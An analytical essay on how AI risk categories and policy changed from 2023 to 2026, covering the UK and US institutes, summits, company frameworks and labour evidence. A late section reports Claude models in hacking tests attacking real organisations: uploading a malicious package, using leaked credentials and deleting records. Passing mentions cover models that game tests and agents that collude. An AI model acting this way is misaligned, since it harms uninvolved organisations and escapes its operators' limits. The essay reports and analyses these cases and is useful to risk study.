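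Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected in 2024, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on crimes such as making images of child sexual abuse. It added that the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Bias, unlike freedom of speech, had been among the institute's four founding subjects.

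Kyle nevertheless insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start. That is hard to reconcile with the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, which promised research on "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely.

Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that his department was dealing with bias through other schemes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on remedies for discrimination. The government had left bias out of the Bletchley summit for a similar reason. But the founding remit had called for testing the most advanced models for discrimination before and after release, which is different from developing remedies.

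The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, was "deeply concerned" about the change. AI Now objected to the agency's new partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory. It argued that putting frontier models into military systems could endanger national security because the models have security weaknesses.

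Loss of control remained a concern of the institute after its name changed. Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" in the speech that announced the new name, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, but ten days later he warned in his letter that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. A ministerial statement to Parliament the same day, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), described the institute as critical to work on those risks. The institute's first grant fund under the new name offered researchers up to £200,000 for projects that included keeping AI systems under human oversight, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*.

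The AI Security Institute now gives seven examples of its research areas, and three concern misalignment or loss of control. *Alignment* research studies how reliably systems behave as intended. *Control* research studies how people can oversee systems that are somewhat misaligned. *Autonomy* research measures whether systems can copy themselves, do AI research alone or evade attempts to control them. Loss of control was one of four subjects in 2023, so its share of the list has grown, though the list doesn't show how the budget is divided. Some of the earlier work on society continues under "human influence" and "societal resilience", but discrimination and privacy are not among the examples.

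### The American institute changes its name twice

The Commerce Department set up the American institute inside NIST. The Biden administration wanted it to develop standards for testing models and identifying AI-generated content, and to study both emerging risks and known harms. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It would focus more on the potential of commercial AI but continue to test for safety and vulnerabilities, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025).

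Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition (*Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, 2025). MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

The remit partly supports both of them. It appears in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, whose title is the center's third name. Staff still test models, but they focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". They also compare American systems with adversaries' systems and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The remit doesn't mention bias or loss of control.

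The word "demonstrable" favours weapons and cyberattacks, which are easier to test for than a model's motives. The remit mentions "covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' systems. A Chinese model that deceived its users would therefore fall more clearly within the remit than an American model that did so.

The center's work has come closer to misalignment than its remit suggests. Its research blog discusses AI agents that cheat on evaluations, which Hendrycks and colleagues call proxy gaming. Staff who test models every day will run into this behaviour even if no one has told them to look for it. NIST also lists guidance from the center on how developers should prepare for incidents during training and testing.

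Outsiders can see less and less of this work. In November 2026 the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, which Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) describes as a test of hacking ability. It had still not released the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

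The center's latest name almost certainly comes from an order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, which replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Some agencies still write "AI", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). Because of the order, counts of "superintelligence" in American documents will show a sudden rise unrelated to concern about machines beyond human ability.

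### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also agreed to a joint scientific report on advanced AI. Britain asked Yoshua Bengio to lead it and had its institute run the secretariat. The report was to summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. An interim version came out in May 2024, and full editions, titled *International AI Safety Report*, followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

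Bengio's team divided the risks into three groups. *Malicious use* is the same as misuse. *Malfunctions* are harms that a system causes without anyone intending them. *Systemic risks* come from the wide use of AI across a society. The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk differently, as a risk specific to the most capable models. Job loss is a systemic risk for Bengio's team but is not on the mandatory list in the EU's code of practice.

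| Group | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of opinion; cyberattacks; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Unreliability; bias; loss of control | Unreliability; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour markets; a global divide in research; market concentration; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour markets; human autonomy |

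The 2025 International AI Safety Report classed both bias and loss of control as malfunctions. Loss of control fits that group less well than bias does, because people can also gradually lose control of systems that work as intended. The report acknowledged this possibility, which it called "passive" loss of control, but concentrated on the "active" kind, in which a system undermines human control.

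The 2026 edition narrowed its scope to emerging risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the research divide lost their own sections. Eleven months earlier, the EU's code had dropped discrimination from its mandatory list under a similar test. The edition's new section on human autonomy covers people who rely on AI so much that their own judgement weakens, so it restores part of the gradual route under another heading.

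Both editions included labour disruption. In 2026 Bengio's team reported no clear effect on total employment, but some signs of weaker demand for young workers in exposed occupations. The evidence on control had also changed, as models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests. In 2023 Shevlane and colleagues could only predict this behaviour.

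### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The summits that followed Bletchley moved away from its two priorities. At Seoul in May 2024, governments gave innovation and inclusivity equal weight with safety. But the ministers' statement was more specific about loss of control than the Bletchley Declaration. It named a model's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for example through deception or by copying itself without permission. The G7's wording on self-copying, seven months earlier, had not mentioned permission. Ministers also singled out the risk that models could help non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons.

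France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. Its main themes were AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Job disruption, which the British had left to other forums, now had its own theme, but loss of control did not. US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to discuss AI's opportunities, not its safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement, and Britain complained that it did not adequately address national security. Kyle renamed the institute three days after the summit closed.

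India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and organised it around people, planet and progress. One of its seven working groups dealt with "safe and trusted AI", while the others covered subjects such as skills, inclusion, science and access to computing resources. The agenda reflected the concerns of many poorer countries, which had worried more about being left out of AI than about losing control of it.

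The hosts' interests explain these changes better than any new evidence about the risks. Each government picked themes on which it hoped to lead, and a summit has no staff to keep a subject on the agenda from one year to the next. The institutes and Bengio's secretariat do have staff, which helps explain why loss of control stayed in their work longer. Even so, the institutes' international network has dropped "safety" from its name, which NIST now gives as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

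### What companies agreed to measure

Sixteen companies made a promise at Seoul that outlasted the meeting. Each would publish a safety framework explaining how it identified severe risks and at what threshold it would consider them intolerable. A company that could not keep a model below its thresholds would not develop or release it. The promise did not list the risks, so the companies chose their own:

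- *Anthropic*, in its policy of October 2024, set thresholds for CBRN weapons and for models that automate AI research.
- *Google DeepMind* covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and deceptive models in February 2025, and added harmful manipulation that September.
- *Meta*, in February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons only.
- *OpenAI*, in April 2025, tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It dropped persuasion, which had been a category in its first framework.
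- *xAI*, in August 2025, had two headings, malicious use and loss of control.

All five frameworks covered weapons, as Biden's executive order did, but none set a threshold for discrimination or job loss. The companies had promised to deal with severe risks, and each could argue that no single model release would cause mass unemployment. The dishonest sales agent would not have reached a weapons or cyberattack threshold, no matter how many customers it cheated.

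Loss of control was harder to measure. xAI tested whether a model states what it believes when pressured to lie, and accepted a dishonesty rate of up to one half. A model could be honest in such a test and still resist shutdown, so the result is weak evidence about control. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly measured the ability to do AI research, which testers can assess by giving a model research tasks. This ability might lead to loss of control because, if AI systems build their successors, models could improve faster than people can check them. The British institute's founding remit had mentioned this possibility in a sentence.

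### Loss of control returns in 2026

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter on automated research dated 28 July 2026, employees of the leading companies warned that progress might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing the automation of AI research. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatures that day, and the total later reached 1,171.

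This was a more modest request than the Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023. The employees wanted the means to slow down if needed, but did not ask anyone to stop. Like the institute, they argued that competition would keep any company or country from slowing down alone. They also explained why control might become harder at a particular stage of development, which the letter had not done.

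As in 2023, people with different fears could support the same text. No leader of Meta had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, signed this letter. So did Laura Weidinger, who had led the DeepMind taxonomies that left out loss of control. Her comment was about a "mindless race" without assurances on governance, safety or the public interest, so she may have signed mainly for structural reasons.

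Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for companies to slow the release of more powerful systems, and other heads of AI companies joined in, according to Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. President Trump preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September he and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

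1. controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an outside auditor;
4. an independent committee of the company's board.

The companies also agreed to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Several of them had recently disclosed that models had done this during testing. The White House commitments of July 2023 included tests for bias but made no promise about alignment. By contrast, in Mascellino's account of the accord, alignment is in the first layer, beside cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and bias, privacy and jobs do not appear.

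The accord has no legal force, but Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

OpenAI went further in November. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits for the whole industry, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). A week later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Laboratories would agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities and would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

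*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the most important step in Altman and Brockman's argument, which is that even a perfectly aligned AI, if it were vastly beyond human understanding, "may also be beyond our control". Many writers in 2023 had treated misalignment and loss of control as the same thing. If the two executives are right to separate them, solving alignment would not be enough to justify building arbitrarily powerful AI.

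Pachocki suggested using *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower scores are better, so a limit would set a minimum score. The measure is precise and takes little compute, but it covers only one ability. A company could make a model far better at long tasks through trial and error without changing how well it predicts text.

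Companies that propose limits on their own industry invite the charge of *regulatory capture*, in which rules end up serving the firms they are supposed to restrain. Critics made much the same charge against licences in 2023, and it has some force against OpenAI's plan. A limit near the level of today's best models would protect the companies that have already reached it, and a rich laboratory can more easily afford to prove that its safeguards work.

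But capture alone does not explain who supports a slowdown. The companies furthest ahead would be the first to reach any limit, and many of the July signatories were employees with no firm to protect. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports a September poll in which 55% of Americans thought slowing AI development would be good. Popular rules can still favour incumbents, so it matters who sets the limits and checks the evidence. The accord lets companies appoint their own auditors, which would worry anyone who takes the charge of capture seriously.

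## What the 2023 lists left out

In 2025 and 2026, researchers described several dangers that they thought earlier work had neglected. Publications from 2023 had already described most of them, but under headings where few readers would have looked.

| Danger | Status in 2023 | Headings it appeared under |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Filed under other headings | Loss of control; AI race; diffusion of responsibility |
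| Seizure of power with AI's help | Filed under another heading | Malicious use |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Mentioned without a category | AI race; future or dangerous capabilities |
| Interacting AI agents | Filed under other headings | Diffusion of responsibility; goal drift |
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | Filed under other headings | Malicious use; loss of control; human-computer interaction |
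| Welfare of AI systems | Almost absent | – |

### Losing power slowly or suddenly

Economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on things they want, and governments need taxpayers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could end this dependence. If machines do the work more cheaply, workers stop getting paid, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies and countries that keep people in charge fall behind those that don't.

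A remedy in one area can cause problems in another. Suppose a government taxes automated companies and pays everyone an income. Citizens can still buy food, but they now depend for their living on a state that no longer needs their work.

Much of this was on the 2023 lists. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that their scenario matches the category Critch and Russell illustrated with the "production web". Hendrycks and colleagues, in their section on the AI race, described people handing over so much work that they lose the skills to take it back. The UK government listed gradual handover as one of two routes to loss of control, but it meant people handing decisions to *misaligned* systems. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence even if every AI system were aligned and did what its owner asked. Critch and Russell had made a similar point, which the UK government's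 paper did not take up.

The argument is a forecast, and there is little historical evidence for it so far. Labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century, through several waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could replace human thinking in almost every field, whereas earlier machines took over narrow tasks. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress.

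Most people could lose power more quickly through a coup. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials willing to obey them, and that AI systems able to do those jobs would remove this check. A head of state might commission military systems that obey one person. A company's leaders might train a hidden loyalty to themselves into models that the army later buys, or keep the most powerful models for their own use.

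Hendrycks and colleagues had described nearly the same danger in 2023 as a form of malicious use. They warned that AI surveillance could let a small group control a population without recruiting millions of citizens as officials. They also noted that restricting powerful AI to a few trusted parties makes terrorism harder but dictatorship easier. The British summit focused on non-state actors, which left out a president who uses AI to stay in office. Better alignment would not help much, because a usurper would want a model that obeys its owner perfectly.

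### Faster research and interacting agents

If AI systems do more of the work of designing their successors, each generation can help build the next one sooner, and people have less time to write tests and laws. Hendrycks and colleagues imagined 10,000 copies of a world-class AI researcher, each working a hundred times faster than a person, and suggested they might make decades of progress in a few months. This assumes research is limited mainly by thinking, but if experiments need scarce chips, the copies would spend much of their time waiting for chips.

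Hendrycks and colleagues discussed this possibility under the AI race, while Shevlane and colleagues listed building AI systems among their nine dangerous capabilities. The UK government mentioned it in a chapter on future capabilities, outside its three headings for risk, though it noted that people might have less time to prepare. The subject is hard to place in a list sorted by type of harm because faster research makes other harms arrive sooner rather than being a harm in itself. By July 2026, employees of leading AI companies considered it important enough for its own open letter.

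Risks among interacting agents are also easy to miss, because developers usually test one system at a time. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe three ways in which groups of agents can fail:

- *Miscoordination*: agents with the same goal fail to cooperate.
- *Conflict*: agents with different goals fail to cooperate.
- *Collusion*: agents cooperate when people want them to compete.

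For example, the AI sales agents of two rival shops might learn to keep prices high even though neither shop asked them to. A tester who examined each agent alone might find nothing wrong.

Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination in simulated traffic. They trained one model to move right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to move left, following an Indian convention. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training, although each followed the rule it had learned. The experiment shows that such failures are possible, but not how common they would be on real roads, because the researchers deliberately gave the models conflicting rules.

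A well-known real case is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies reacted to one another and wiped more than $1 trillion off American shares within minutes. Critch and Russell cited it in 2023 as an example of diffused responsibility. Hendrycks and colleagues discussed interacting agents as a cause of goal drift, while the UK government mentioned AI systems working together only as a way to make them more capable. Slattery and colleagues added a subdomain for interactions between AI systems after the first edition of their repository, though only 5% of the frameworks they had collected by then covered the subject.

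### Chatbots as companions, and their own welfare

A companion chatbot is always available and requires nothing in return, so a lonely person may come to prefer it to other people. The company that sells the chatbot has little reason to discourage this, because it wants customers to keep coming back.

In 2023, both the UK government and Hendrycks and colleagues cited evidence of such attachment, but neither treated the user's isolation as the main harm. Hendrycks and colleagues reported that hundreds of thousands of people were already paying for chatbots marketed as lovers and friends. They put the subject under malicious use because they worried that powerful people could spread disinformation through these artificial friends. The UK government quoted a user who was "happily retired from human relationships", and put the subject under loss of control because an AI system might use intimacy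 to manipulate people.

DeepMind's taxonomies came closer to covering dependence on AI, with an area for harms from human-computer interaction. China's interim measures on generative AI went further and required companies to keep children from becoming dependent on their services.

The welfare of AI systems received much less attention. If some systems have experiences that matter to them, such as suffering, a company that runs millions of copies could do harm on a vast scale without knowing it, and nobody has a reliable test to rule this out. Yudkowsky briefly raised the possibility in TIME that developers would accidentally create conscious minds that ought to have rights. Hendrycks and colleagues treated rights for AI as a danger to people. They feared that users who grew fond of chatbots would demand rights for them, and that systems with rights could then develop outside human control.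 Even in the later edition of Slattery and colleagues' repository, only 3% of frameworks covered AI welfare.

### Harm with more than one cause

The British summit's two categories, misuse and loss of control, work best when a harm has one main cause. ChaosGPT was an early mixed case. A month after OpenAI released GPT-4, an open-source project bypassed the model's safety filters and turned it into an agent with instructions to "destroy humanity". It collected research on nuclear weapons and posted tweets, but it could not make long-term plans or hack computers. Hendrycks and colleagues classed it as malicious use because people had given the order. The UK government discussed the same kind of danger under loss of control, because a system told to preserve itself might resist its operators. Both descriptions are accurate, so a list that allows only one category per risk leaves out part of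 the danger.

A more serious mixed case became public in 2026. Anthropic tests the hacking skills of its Claude models by asking them to break into a target machine and find hidden information. In September it published an assessment of four incidents in which models had attacked real organisations during these tests. Irregular, a testing company that Anthropic had named in July, ran the exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

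The incident that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. The model needed an email address, and tried to use payment credentials and cryptocurrency to get the phone number required for registration. When this failed, it found a free disposable address and opened an account on PyPI, a public library of Python software. It uploaded a malicious package, which 15 systems installed, and used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because its name resembled the fictional target's. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

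In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models regularly wrote that they were in a simulation. By September it no longer took those statements at face value. Researchers had rerun the Mythos 5 incident from several points, changing the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real had little effect, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Anthropic decided that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that justified carrying on, and judged its conduct reckless and misaligned. Anthropic found no attempt by the model to hide anything and no goal beyond the assigned task.

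The attacks required a human error and a model that was both capable of carrying them out and willing to take risks with other people's computers. Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. A more cautious model would have stopped, as one of the four eventually did.

Misuse is the wrong label because the testers had a legitimate reason to request an attack and meant no harm. Loss of control fits only partly, because the models did not resist their operators. But some runs lasted more than a day, and Anthropic discovered the break-ins only when it searched its records afterwards.

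The label affects what people fix. Someone who read only the July account would fix the network, while the September assessment also gives a reason to change how the models are trained. Fixing the network would not have been enough in a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet, and it took unauthorised actions there too.

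METR, the testing group formerly called ARC Evals, is investigating independently, which matters because Anthropic has an interest in how people judge its models. Newer models also need watching, since Mythos 5's two successors took severely harmful action about 30% of the time in a simulated version of the PyPI case, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic is unsure how well these figures predict behaviour outside a simulation.

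*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes each risk along several dimensions, such as intent and the number of agents involved, instead of giving it a single label. This avoids forcing a choice between categories, but it can produce vague answers. For gradual loss of control, three of the entries are "variable", which would not give an official much to act on.

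### Fewer first jobs

Job loss and cyberattacks were both familiar subjects in 2023, and evidence from 2026 shows how well the lists described them.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analyzed records from the American payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of firms. It divided occupations into five groups by how much of their work a language model might do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left young workers' employment in the exposed groups about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of economy-wide job losses.

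An earlier version of the study gave a headline figure of 16%, but that estimate adjusted for changes at individual firms. By the simpler measure used now, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and has since grown by about four percentage points.

These results match neither of two predictions from 2023, Andreessen's abundance of new jobs and the mass unemployment that Hendrycks and colleagues feared. The gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, and much less because they dismissed more of them. Counting only dismissals, as a literal reading of "job loss" suggests, would therefore miss most of it. The British discussion paper identified IT, finance and law as the most exposed sectors, but it did not consider that the effect might depend on a worker's age.

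AI may not be the main cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive and caution that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

Other research is mixed. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cites Johnston and Makridis, who found that employment grew in sectors more exposed to AI, using American data up to 2024. It also cites Tucker, who found that early-career hiring fell in exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT's release, though some of that trend may have started earlier. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain.

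The pattern of the declines is the best evidence that AI contributed. They are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is steady or rising where people mostly use it to assist their work. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. Higher interest rates alone would not explain either fact.

### More attacks of a familiar kind

The UK government's October 2023 forecast about cyberattacks has held up well. The government expected AI to make attacks faster, more effective and larger in scale, and thought defenders might fall behind in the short term.

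Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had increased markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The centre found that AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The 2023 paper had also warned of new techniques, but the centre did not consider these attacks novel. It thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

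Misuse is the right heading for these attacks, and security staff already know many of the remedies. But the heading covers only attacks with a human culprit. Mythos 5 used similar skills against real companies that nobody had asked it to attack.

### The case for a short list

A usable list has to leave things out. About 100 people attended the two-day Bletchley summit, and they could not have discussed all of the more than 1,600 risks in Slattery and colleagues' repository. Critch and Russell argued that a taxonomy is useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions. By that standard, a short list is better than a complete one if only the short one leads to a test or a law. The UK government described its paper as "by no means conclusive" and warned that it had left out many risks.

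Critics also benefit from hindsight. Someone writing in 2026 can pick the omissions that later seemed important and forget those that never mattered, but an author in 2023 had to choose without knowing which risks would matter. A fairer test is what the author could have known at the time, and what somebody would have done differently if the risk had been on the list.

By this test, the strongest criticism is the lack of a separate heading for emotional dependence on chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues and the UK government both had access to the evidence, and a heading might have led someone to measure the harm to users. The case for listing gradual disempowerment is weaker. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it, so a government that listed it in 2023 would have had little to propose beyond research and monitoring. The case for listing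 AI welfare is also weaker, because nobody knew how to tell whether a system could suffer.

This defence is more convincing for a list written for one meeting than for one that others reuse. The British government could leave bias to other forums, but an institution that later copies the summit's categories may not check whether those forums dealt with bias.
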